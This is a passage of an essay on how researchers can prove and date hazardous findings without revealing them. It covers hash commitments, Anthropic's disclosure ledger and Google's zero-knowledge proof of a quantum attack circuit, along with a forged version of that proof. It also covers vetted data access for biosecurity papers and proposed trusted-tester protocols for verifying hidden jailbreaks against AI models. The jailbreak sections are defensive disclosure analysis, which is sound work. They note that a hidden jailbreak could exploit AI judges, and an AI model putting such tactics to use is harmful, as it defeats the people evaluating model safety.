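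Outsiders do keep some records. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public mailing list for software security on 23 May 2026, gave the ledger's headline figure of 1,596 flaws reported by Anthropic. If the post had also included the hashes, anyone could now use the list's archive to show that Anthropic had made those commitments by that day.

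A researcher can get the same protection by posting her code to a public mailing list herself or by using a timestamping service. The service receives only c, adds the time and digitally signs the two together, so it never learns what she found. Each new record can include a hash of the one before. This makes backdating hard if many people keep copies of the latest record, because inserting an older record would change every hash that follows. The timestamp shows that she had the text by that date, although she may have had it earlier.

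### What a date cannot prove

Opening a commitment proves that someone had a particular text, but the text may be wrong. Anthropic reports that outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the flaws Claude had suggested and confirmed 6,009. A commitment to any of the other 367 would still have opened correctly. The student would still need somebody to test her jailbreak, or some way to prove that it works without revealing it.

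A commitment also cannot show that whoever made it did the work. If the student reports her jailbreak to a company first, an employee could commit to her text before she does. She should therefore publish c before she tells anybody. She should also include her name in m. Otherwise, a rival could copy c onto his own web page and claim it as his once she opened it.

A dishonest researcher could also commit to many guesses and reveal only those that turn out to be right. Suppose he writes fifty short descriptions of possible weaknesses in a new model, tests none of them, and publishes a separate commitment to each. If each guess has an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, he has about a 92 per cent chance of being right at least once. When somebody else finds one of the weaknesses he described, he opens the matching commitment and claims to have known about it for months.

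Counting his codes would not fully solve this, because he could list the codes for all fifty guesses, hash the list and publish only that hash. An honest finder uses the same method to keep her recipe separate. A better defence is to require evidence that a guesser would not have. The opened text should contain the exact inputs, or at least a code for them that a trusted checker has opened, and the results of tests on named versions of the model.

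Anthropic's ledger shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge unopened commitments. Some months after the launch, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found that the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed flaws, and questioned how accurate the findings were. Anthropic says that editing a finding's details creates a new hash and a new entry, and that it marks the old one as withdrawn, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the finding was wrong. But when Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only a hash and a date, and can't tell whether it was correcting a typing error or retracting a bad guess.

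The remedy is a compulsory opening date. When a claimant committed to a finding, she would name the date by which she would open it. If she missed that date, she would lose her claim to priority, and the failure to open would stay on her public record. This rule would also have helped Halban and Kowarski, because it would have given someone a reason to look in the safe.

Anthropic's policy works roughly like this, but the company sets the dates and can move them. The deadline is now 90 days after it reports a flaw. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, but allows extensions and other exceptions. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings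 that were past the 90 days and still hidden. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone could make the same count from the public page.

A rule that forced full disclosure of a jailbreak could do more harm than the delay it prevented, because the student's method may still work on downloaded models that no company can repair. On the compulsory date, she should therefore have to disclose only that the finding exists, its class and its severity. If the method is still dangerous on that day, she could show it to an independent checker, who would publicly confirm that it matched the code.

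### When waiting costs nothing

Even a perfectly reliable date does not stop a rival from publishing first and taking the credit. Garrity gives the example of AISLE, a company that found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. An earlier hash from Anthropic might have shown that it had found the flaw independently. But AISLE had already made OpenSSL's users safer, and many people would think that deserved more credit than publishing a hash.

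The value of a deposit therefore depends on what other researchers do when someone opens it. Let q be the share of the credit that the finder keeps if a rival publishes while she waits and she then opens her commitment. With a rediscovery rate λ and a wait of T, the average loss calculated earlier becomes

(1 − q)(1 − e^(−λT))

If q is 0, the deposit makes no difference. If q is one half, the deposit halves the loss, from 39 per cent to about 19 per cent for a 90-day wait when rediscovery takes six months on average. The loss falls to zero only if q is 1 or no rival could publish. Breit's censorship worked mainly by restraining rivals. A student in 2026 cannot expect every other jailbreaker to join a pact, so she needs q to be close to 1.

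Cryptography alone cannot secure the student's credit. She needs a date that others trust and a text complete enough to show that she had the same result. She also has to be free to reveal that text, which an NDA may prevent. Above all, journals and employers have to treat the deposit date as the date of discovery. Scooped teams in the Protein Data Bank had reliable deposit dates but still lost credit. A conference could change this for hazardous findings by announcing that it would judge originality by the deposit date, and would consider a paper from a finder who had waited for a fix even if somebody else had published first.

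Fixing the date this way would remove the risk of losing priority, but the credit would still come late. A student who applies for jobs during the embargo can show an employer a dated string of letters and numbers, but the employer can't tell whether it stands for a breakthrough or something worthless.

Full credit for deposits would also be a bad rule for ordinary science, because it would reward secrecy. In Heesen's first race, with two steps worth 16 units each, a researcher who works three times as fast as her rival publishes the first step because that brings her 28 units on average, against 27 for hiding it. If a deposit guaranteed her the 16 units for the first step, she could hide it and also have a 15-in-16 chance of winning the second, because her rival would have to solve the first without her help. Hiding would then bring her 31 units on average, so she would do better not to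 share.

A conference that accepted deposits for every kind of paper would give its fastest researchers a reason to hide their intermediate results. It could avoid most of this by accepting a deposit only when an independent reader agreed that early publication would be dangerous, and by setting a date to open the deposit soon after the expected fix.

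## Can others check a claim whose method is withheld?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Unlike a hash commitment, it can sometimes show that a hidden finding is real. In March 2026 Google Quantum AI, the company's quantum computing group, announced that it had found a way for a future quantum computer to break widely used cryptography with far fewer computing resources. It gave a zero-knowledge proof instead of publishing the method. About two months later an outsider published a method that was roughly as good, and the Google researcher who had found the original said the team should publish openly in future.

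### Convincing someone without showing them

Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) explains the idea with a puzzle, which is to colour a network of dots joined by lines so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This can be very hard on a large network. A prover who has a solution covers all the dots. The verifier picks a line, and the prover uncovers the dots at its two ends. If their colours differ, the prover covers them again and secretly swaps the colours around before the next round, so that all the red dots might become blue.

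In each round, the verifier learns only that two joined dots have different colours, which is true in every solution. But a prover without a solution must have at least one line with the same colour at both ends. If the network has 100 lines and the verifier picks one at random each round, that prover's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most (1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

A published proof has to convince readers who can't ask the prover anything. Cryptographers usually solve this by computing the verifier's questions from a hash of what the prover has already committed to. The prover can't pick convenient questions, because any change to the committed material also changes the questions.

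### What Google proved

The owner of a Bitcoin has a private key, which authorises payments, and a public key calculated from it. Anyone who could work backwards from the public key to the private key could take the money. That would mean solving a problem about points on an elliptic curve, which would take an ordinary computer far too long. A large enough quantum computer could solve it with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one that large, so researchers estimate how many qubits, the quantum version of bits, the attack would need. They also estimate the number of Toffoli gates, the basic operations that largely determine how long the attack would take.

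Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported that 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would be enough to find a private key, as would 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the error-prone kind that engineers build, could find a key in about nine minutes.

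Shor's algorithm spends most of its effort adding points on the curve, over and over. The team had found a cheaper circuit, or list of quantum operations, for doing one such addition. It kept the circuit secret and proved a statement about it in four steps:

1. The team published a hash of the circuit, which fixed exactly which circuit the claim was about.
2. It wrote a public program that reads the secret circuit and checks its size. One version had to use at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.
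3. The program generates 9,024 test inputs from a hash of the circuit, simulates the circuit on each one, and compares the result with the correct sum. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only a restricted set of quantum operations.
4. The team ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that produces a short proof that a known program ran correctly on a hidden input.

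The security firm Trail of Bits gives a toy example of the last step. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof convinces a reader that the program ran properly, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests would be at most

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

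That is far too small for anyone to cheat by trying one circuit after another. The proof doesn't show that the circuit is always right, but that isn't necessary, because an error rate of 1 per cent would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1 per cent of the time.

The rest of the argument is public. The full attack needs 28 additions, each with table lookups that take another 3 × 2¹⁶ gates. The version with fewer qubits therefore needs 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million claimed. The nine minutes and the 500,000 physical qubits depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover.

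### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had published in full their earlier attacks on RSA, another kind of cryptography. This time, Babbush and colleagues thought that better machines were getting close enough that a detailed blueprint could help attackers. They still wanted to make public how much computing resource an attack needs, since people who overestimate it may put off replacing their cryptography.

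They also worried about publishing numbers without evidence. A cryptocurrency is worth something only while people trust it, so an unsupported claim that someone could soon break it might do damage even if false. The proof was meant to let sceptics check the numbers. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to do the same.

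Earlier researchers had tried zero-knowledge proofs on software flaws that were already public, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he writes that the news reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction would need and did not publish. The cryptographers he most respects rejected the comparison. They told him their field had decades of experience with such decisions, "and the answer is that you publish."

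### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a false proof of a better circuit than Google's. The supposed circuit had 1,164 qubits, about half as many total operations as Google's, and no Toffoli gates. Google's original software accepted the proof, although no such circuit exists. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had made the proof by exploiting mistakes in Google's checking program.

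One mistake let Ryan label operations so that the program ran them without counting them. His circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates. Another mistake let him erase a qubit in a single step, which the rules of quantum computing forbid. These tricks still left him with 1,288 qubits, so he also had to improve the arithmetic to beat Google on every measure.

A count of zero Toffoli gates would have made any expert suspicious. But Ryan could have had the program report any number, including one slightly better than Google's, and nobody could have distinguished that proof from a real one by examining it. Google fixed the mistakes and issued new proofs for the same circuits, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims were unaffected.

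Readers of an ordinary paper have to trust its authors and referees, but readers of Google's proof also had to trust a program, the compiler that translated it, and the proof software. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published its checking program with good instructions. A researcher who hides her method should at least publish everything about how she tested it.

### Two months of secrecy

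On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He published the design and the code, following his field's usual practice of making results fully reproducible.

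Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement about a year earlier, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the Google team never expected the secret to last the year, because it had already published the main idea. The most demanding part of adding two points is a multiplication, and the team had described a way to do such multiplications with fewer qubits in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read that paper and saw how to use it.

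He was unusually well placed to do so. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, notes that Schrottenloher had also helped set that year's record for the fewest qubits in this kind of attack. A less expert reader might have needed much longer, so two months is a poor guide to how soon an ordinary criminal would have succeeded.

A limited disclosure can fail even faster. On 16 October 2017, researchers announced that millions of RSA keys made with a popular software library were easy to break, but held back the details for a later paper. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, tried to work out the attack without waiting for the paper. According to the extracts in TechBeacon's *ROCA #fail*, they succeeded in less than a week, and their version ran faster than the original. They also guessed that serious attackers had discovered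 the flaw years earlier.

### A contest in the open

Google's paper also prompted a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, which began on 30 May. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe in *ECDSA.Fail* how more than a hundred people, most of them working with AI agents, competed to design the circuit for one addition with the lowest score. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. Each accepted improvement went into a public repository, where anybody could build on it. By 26 July participants had made over 400 accepted improvements and cut the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion.

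Google's better score was 2.993 billion, so the contest's winning circuit had beaten it by 50 per cent. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the contest gave each circuit one of the two points in advance. In the efficient form of Shor's algorithm, the quantum computer has to look that point up during the calculation. Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to do this, which raised its score to about 35 per cent below Google's.

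| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, fewer qubits** | 1,175 or less | 2.7 million or less | 3.17 billion |
| **Google, fewer gates** | 1,425 or less | 2.1 million or less | 2.99 billion |
| **Schrottenloher, fewer qubits** | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.85 billion |
| **Schrottenloher, fewer gates** | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.69 billion |
| **Contest, best on 26 July** | 1,151 | 1.3 million | 1.50 billion |
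| **Contest, adapted for the full algorithm** | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 1.96 billion |

The adapted circuit's figures include looking up the point, which the Google and Schrottenloher figures leave out. After 26 July, a participant reduced the contest score again, to 1.259 billion.

The contest used Google's testing method, which participants found a way to exploit. The test inputs depend on the circuit, so an edit that doesn't change the calculation still produces new inputs. A participant could keep making such edits until the circuit happened to pass. The best circuit on 26 July passed all 9,024 of its own tests but failed 0.192 per cent of 100,000 independent ones. A circuit with that error rate has only about a 1 in 34 million chance of passing any one set of tests, but a computer can try a great many sets. An error rate this low does little harm to Shor's algorithm. It might matter a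 lot for other claims, and readers should know how many attempts a claimant could have made.

AI agents did not find the crucial idea by themselves. The Google paper that contained it was public, but no contest entry used the idea until Schrottenloher showed how to apply it to elliptic curves. Long and colleagues point out that the contest was then only days old and had few participants. After Schrottenloher's paper came out, the agents quickly adopted and improved the design.

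### Who got the credit

Google's proof was enough to secure priority for the result. Schrottenloher says at the start of his paper that Babbush and colleagues had reduced the computing resources needed for the attack, and Gidney congratulated him on being "the first to match our circuits". Nobody seems to have argued that Google lost priority by withholding the method.

Long and colleagues credit the central idea to Google's earlier, open paper on the other algorithm, and its use on elliptic curves to Schrottenloher. Gidney says Google's hidden circuits relied on the same key ideas, so Google had probably used them on elliptic curves first. But other researchers could learn the technique only from Schrottenloher, and they built on his paper.

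Ryan got credit for finding the mistakes in the proof. Google thanks him in the revised paper, and Gidney thanks him on his blog. The contest recorded which participant made each accepted improvement and which AI model they said they had used, and the report on the contest names many of the participants as authors.

Google's researchers were already well known and could share the credit without much harm to their careers. A doctoral student who proved she had a result but withheld the method would have a harder time writing a thesis about it if someone else became known for the method.

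### Should Google have published openly?

Gidney gives three reasons why he thinks zero-knowledge proofs will fail to keep this kind of research secret. First, the announcement attracts attention. Very few people work on quantum computing, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number working on a particular problem by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. Third, criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

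It is hard to say how much the announcement sped up Schrottenloher's work. Nobody else had published the improvement in the first ten months or so after Gidney found it, and then Schrottenloher published it within about two months of the proof. But the paper that revealed the idea came out only in October 2025, according to Ivezic, and an expert might soon have made the connection anyway.

Besides showing that a better circuit existed, the proof gave rivals an exact number of qubits to aim for. Ryan pointed out that one well-known approach would need about 512 extra qubits, so anyone using it to match Google's figures would have to find a way to avoid them. Google could have revealed less by proving a looser limit, such as 1,500 qubits, but defenders would then have had a less accurate estimate.

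Gidney's worry about threats seems strongest when only one person has a method and attackers could use it immediately. A hash commitment doesn't carry the same risk, because it doesn't show that the method works.

Google originally argued that defenders needed the numbers and attackers needed the circuits. Defenders did get the numbers first, through the proof. But the two-month delay in releasing the circuits protected almost nobody, because no quantum computer could have run them in that time and replacing the world's elliptic-curve cryptography will take years. Google's own target for completing the change is 2029. Secrecy also hurt defenders. Once Schrottenloher had published a method that others could improve, they soon found that the attack needed considerably fewer resources than Google's figures suggested.

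A two-month delay could be very useful for a jailbreak, because attackers can use it immediately and a company can often block it within weeks. In the earlier example with a 30-day fix, slow attackers had a working method for an average of 2.4 days if the finder reported it privately, and for the full 30 days if the finder published it. If the finder reports privately but also publishes a proof on the first day, and the publicity cuts the attackers' average search from 180 days to 60, the attackers have the method for an average of 6.4 days.

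By that estimate, announcing a proof immediately is much safer than publishing the method, but saying nothing until the company has a fix is safer still. The proof would be most useful after the fix, when the finder wants credit but the method still works on downloaded models. Trail of Bits makes a related point about software, where the usual recommendation is to wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing the details. A proof can't replace that publication, because defenders learn from the details too.

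### Why a jailbreak is harder to prove

Google could write a program that determined with certainty whether its circuit had added two points correctly. There is no comparable program for deciding whether a model has given dangerous help, since an answer that sounds alarming may be wrong. AI judges make mistakes, and a claimant who keeps her method secret could design it to exploit them. Ryan did something similar to Google's program. If a hidden jailbreak worked by producing nonsense that the judge scored highly, readers of the proof would not know.

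To prove that a jailbreak works, the virtual machine would also have to run the model inside the proof, or rely on someone else's record of what the model wrote. Google's proof covered billions of processor steps, but a large AI model may need hundreds of billions of calculations for each word. The student doesn't have the weights of a hosted model, so only the company could produce a proof that runs the model. She could attempt one for a downloadable model.

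Even then, the proof would apply only to the version she tested. The answer to a sum on an elliptic curve doesn't change, but a company can change its model or filters overnight. Many models also generate text partly at random, so the same input may work on one try and fail on the next.

Another difficulty is that test requests about biological weapons would have to stay secret, for the same reason as in a company's bounty. Google could let anyone see how it generated its inputs, because a list of points on a curve is not dangerous. Long and colleagues say that contests like theirs work less well when evaluation is unreliable or too expensive to repeat, and evaluation of jailbreaks can be both.

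A company could make part of the test exact by giving the model a random password and training it to protect the password with the same safeguards it uses for weapons information. A program can check whether the model has revealed the password, and nobody is hurt if it has. But a trick that extracts a password may not get the model to explain how to grow a pathogen, so extracting the password would be evidence about the safeguards rather than proof of a dangerous jailbreak.

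### A trusted tester

A more practical substitute is to have somebody both sides trust run the hidden method and report what happened. The student would first turn her jailbreak into a program that takes any forbidden request and produces the input for the model. The test could then go like this:

1. The student publishes a hash commitment to her program.
2. The tester records which version of the model it will use, with which settings, and only then draws requests at random from a confidential collection.
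3. The tester runs the program on an isolated computer and sends its output to the model. It also sends the model the same requests without the jailbreak.
4. Experts score the answers without knowing which ones came from the jailbreak.
5. The tester publishes the hash, the model version, the scoring rule, both success rates, and the number of times the student has tried before.

Twenty random requests could be enough for the tester. If a jailbreak worked on no more than half of all requests, its chance of succeeding on all 20 would be at most 0.5²⁰, which is less than one in a million. If the experts also mistook a fifth of the failures for successes, the chance of 20 apparent successes would be at most 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the result would still be convincing. This assumes that the experts' mistakes are random and that the student can't keep submitting new versions until one passes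 by chance. The tester should therefore publish the number of attempts.

A recent quantum computing prize shows why the comparison without the jailbreak is essential. The company Project Eleven rewarded a researcher for using a quantum computer to break a very small elliptic-curve key. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that an ordinary program had done all the work and could find the key just as well from random noise. The winner had written in their own notes that noise alone could be enough, but the three judges awarded the prize anyway. In a post about the affair, Gidney says that good experimenters also check that a method "breaks when it should break."

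Outsiders caught that mistake because they could read the winner's code. They couldn't read a hidden jailbreak, so the tester would have to think of the ways it might mislead. For example, the student's program might contain information about weapons and prompt the model to repeat it. The tester could check for this by sending the same inputs to a weak model that knows little about the subject. If the weak model gave equally useful answers, the information must have come from the program.

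The tester also couldn't easily hide the jailbreak from the company, because every input to a hosted model goes to the company's computers. The student should therefore report the jailbreak to the company before the test begins. The company would have to keep an unrepaired copy of the model available to the tester. Otherwise, it could block the method during the test and make the student's claim look false.

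A successful test would give her something to show an employer, though readers would have to trust the tester, which a sound zero-knowledge proof wouldn't require. Twenty successes out of twenty would show that the jailbreak works, but not whether she has discovered a new kind of weakness or made a small change to an old trick. That difference matters for her career, and somebody has to read the method to judge it.

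## Can peer review judge work that few people may see?

A conference referee who reads the student's jailbreak paper can judge both whether her result is sound and whether it is safe to print. Referees are used to judging soundness, which here means checking that her tests were fair, that the models' answers were really harmful and that the method is new. A good AI security researcher could do most of that. Judging whether the paper is safe to print takes other knowledge, such as what attackers can already do and how close the companies are to a fix.

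The two judgements don't always agree. If the student has exaggerated her success rate, referees should reject the paper, but a method that works on 40 per cent of requests instead of 80 is still useful to an attacker. The safety of publishing also changes with time. Instructions that would be reckless to print in March may do little harm in June if every affected model has changed by then.

In AI, authors usually decide for themselves whether a method is safe to publish, by posting a preprint while the conference is still reviewing the paper. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, notes that conferences generally tolerate this. A referee who thinks the method is too dangerous can recommend rejection, but that only deprives the author of a conference publication, because the method is already online.

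Papers could also be checked before peer review. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions for material that might be a biosecurity risk, although an author it turns away can still post the work on her own website. A conference could also refuse to consider a jailbreak paper if the authors had posted the method before the companies had a chance to fix the problem. Journals used the same kind of pressure to get crystallographers to deposit their data. The conference's rule would only affect people who want to publish there, and many jailbreakers on social media don't.

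### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to keep part of a paper out of print concerned H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for the research, and the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both manuscripts.

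In December the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if the government could get the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, for instance to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

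Nobody managed to set up the restricted access in time. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. A redacted version would have been useful only if someone could quickly settle who would hold the missing sections, who could read them and which country's laws applied, and the experts did not think that was practical.

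The advisory board met again at the end of March, with revised manuscripts and new information from the authors. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained, among other things, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to what many people had understood from the news. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he had obtained an export licence from the Dutch government.

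The board reversed its advice within about four months, although the main experiments were the same. Its members had to predict what a criminal or a hostile state might do with a result, and a few facts about the virus could reasonably change their minds, so the reversal doesn't mean they were careless. But it suggests that a single judgment about how dangerous a result is deserves less confidence than a judgment about whether the result is sound, which other laboratories can eventually test.

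Both teams kept their credit, and the delay set them back months rather than years. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta by the time the board gave its advice, so everyone in the field knew that such a virus existed and roughly how serious it was. The board was trying to withhold only the instructions for making it, which was sensible, but nobody had set up a place to keep them.

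### How rarely journals find a dangerous paper

Biology journals had been watching for such papers since the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, issued a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and should then ask for changes or decline to publish.

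Editors seldom reached that conclusion. The American Society for Microbiology publishes many of the journals most likely to receive dangerous work. Early in its screening, it reported giving some 300 of about 14,000 manuscripts an extra check because they dealt with listed dangerous organisms, and sending only two for further discussion. *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (Resnik, Barner and Dinse, 2011) reports responses from 155 journals. Fewer than one in ten had a written policy on research that people could misuse, and a similarly small share had reviewed any such research in the previous five years.

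These figures are only a minimum, because a journal without a policy is probably not looking very hard for hazardous papers. Such papers may really be that rare, but the figures are weak evidence against a much higher number. Microbiologists also have a list of organisms to start from, while AI conferences have no similar list to help them tell a new universal jailbreak from the many fairly harmless papers with "jailbreak" in the title.

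Withholding part of a paper can also make its mistakes harder to find. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by a Californian team about what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The team withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because it knew of no effective antitoxin. In 2015 US government scientists reported that an existing antitoxin had neutralised the toxin in their tests. Withholding the sequence made sense given what the team believed, but most of the specialists who might have doubted the claim did not have the data to test it.

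In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS began asking for impact statements and started an ethics review. Technical reviewers can flag a paper that worries them, and specialists then advise the people who decide whether to accept it. In the first year, about a dozen of more than 9,000 submissions went through this process. The specialists also consider matters such as privacy, consent and bias, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found the method dangerous.

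Shevlane studied the new conference rules alongside OpenAI's restricted releases of two language models. He concludes that progress in changing how AI researchers share their work has been slow, and that the field's existing institutions give new rules "an insecure footing". Preprints cause the same problem for the ethics review at NeurIPS as for ordinary refereeing.

### Restricted data in *Science*

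In October 2025 *Science* published a paper that left out its most dangerous data but had a working system for giving vetted researchers access to them. *When AI Meets Biology*, a post by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, explains how he and his colleagues arrived at that system.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence would produce a known toxin or a protein from a dangerous virus. Most of this software looks for sequences that resemble those on a list. In late 2023 Horvitz's team began to test whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat the software by rewriting a listed sequence. The new sequence would not closely resemble the original, but its protein might fold into much the same shape and still do harm.

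A team led by Bruce Wittmann used AI tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, and ran them through four screening programs. It used computer predictions to identify the variants most likely to work like the originals. Not all the programs could reliably detect them. The team then spent ten months working in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop and distribute patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the final versions of the programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The team published in *Science* only after the patches were widely in use.

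The study's researchers did not make any of the proteins. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University calls this an important limitation, which the paper acknowledges. Producing a useful quantity of a working toxin takes skill, equipment and money, and many of the variants might turn out to be impractical. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins supports him, as it suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to disguise a protein from the patched software while keeping it working.

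Before publishing, the team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what it should release. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. The paper describes the problem and the results. The team sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard, from fairly safe summaries up to the software that produced the variants.

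The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to this material. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving anything. IBBIS can release material publicly when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. Someone is therefore responsible for deciding when to open the files, which was not true of the nuclear papers in the Royal Society's safe. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

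The authors got both credit and secrecy because *Science* accepted vetted access in place of open data. They have an ordinary paper in a leading journal, with their names and a date on it, that anybody can read and cite. Horvitz believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had withheld a sequence, but that is simpler than setting up tiers of data and a committee to decide who may see them.

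Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the same arrangement for a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, so researchers who want the supplementary data have to ask IBBIS. The team cut variants from the earlier study into short pieces to see whether the patched programs would still recognise them. Two of the four did so reliably with pieces as short as 50 letters of DNA, and updated versions of the other two improved.

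Most of the follow-up's authors also worked on the original paper, so the follow-up doesn't show how easily a sceptical stranger could get access. One author of both papers, Tessa Alexanian, works at IBBIS, and several others work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. Anyone who wants to prove the paper wrong therefore has to apply to an organisation with some stake in the paper being right. The committee may be fair, and IBBIS could make that easier to believe by publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

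Other groups have found this kind of arrangement hard to staff and fund. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), includes an anonymous case that looks a lot like IBBIS. The organisation in that case expected to spend staff time checking each applicant, and possibly money on lawyers. NTI also found that most journals, and many funders, still require authors to make data and tools openly available. A group at a US national laboratory had very few journals to choose from because it had kept its epidemic model closed at the government's request.

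Vetting can also be unfair. For the riskiest tools, NTI suggests checking an applicant's publications and grant documents, and whether their institution supports the project. It warns that such tests favour people at rich, established institutions over newcomers and researchers in poorer countries. The tests would also shut out many of those best at finding jailbreaks, who may have neither a university post nor a grant.

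The student could copy much of the IBBIS arrangement, but a conference or a group of AI companies would have to fund it. She would also need stricter limits on access. Nobody can memorise 70,000 protein sequences, but the idea behind a jailbreak may fit in a paragraph, and withdrawing access won't make a reader who has understood it forget it. For most applicants, it would be better if the organisation holding the jailbreak ran tests for them and reported the results.

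### Letting the claim shrink with the audience

Readers still have to decide how much to believe when they can't see the evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that the fewer people can check a paper, the less it should be allowed to claim. They focus mainly on papers that present an advanced model as safe enough to release. Such claims influence governments, yet companies often withhold the test questions, the scoring rules or the model itself.

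Under the proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper and assign each one to a tier.

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| **Controlled** | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with stated qualifications |
| **Restricted** | Nobody outside the authors' organisation | Background only, and never a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

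Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. The panel could decide that material in the controlled tier was not sensitive and should be made public. This power matters because companies can call a finding hazardous when it is only embarrassing. Each accepted paper would carry a label showing how far outsiders had been able to check it.

For a controlled claim, the panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which the claim is that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 questions about weapons. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but notes, among other caveats, that the AI judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8 per cent of a sample and that nobody tested the model as an agent that can use tools. Unlike a bare "accepted", this statement shows readers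 who never see the questions where the evidence is weak.

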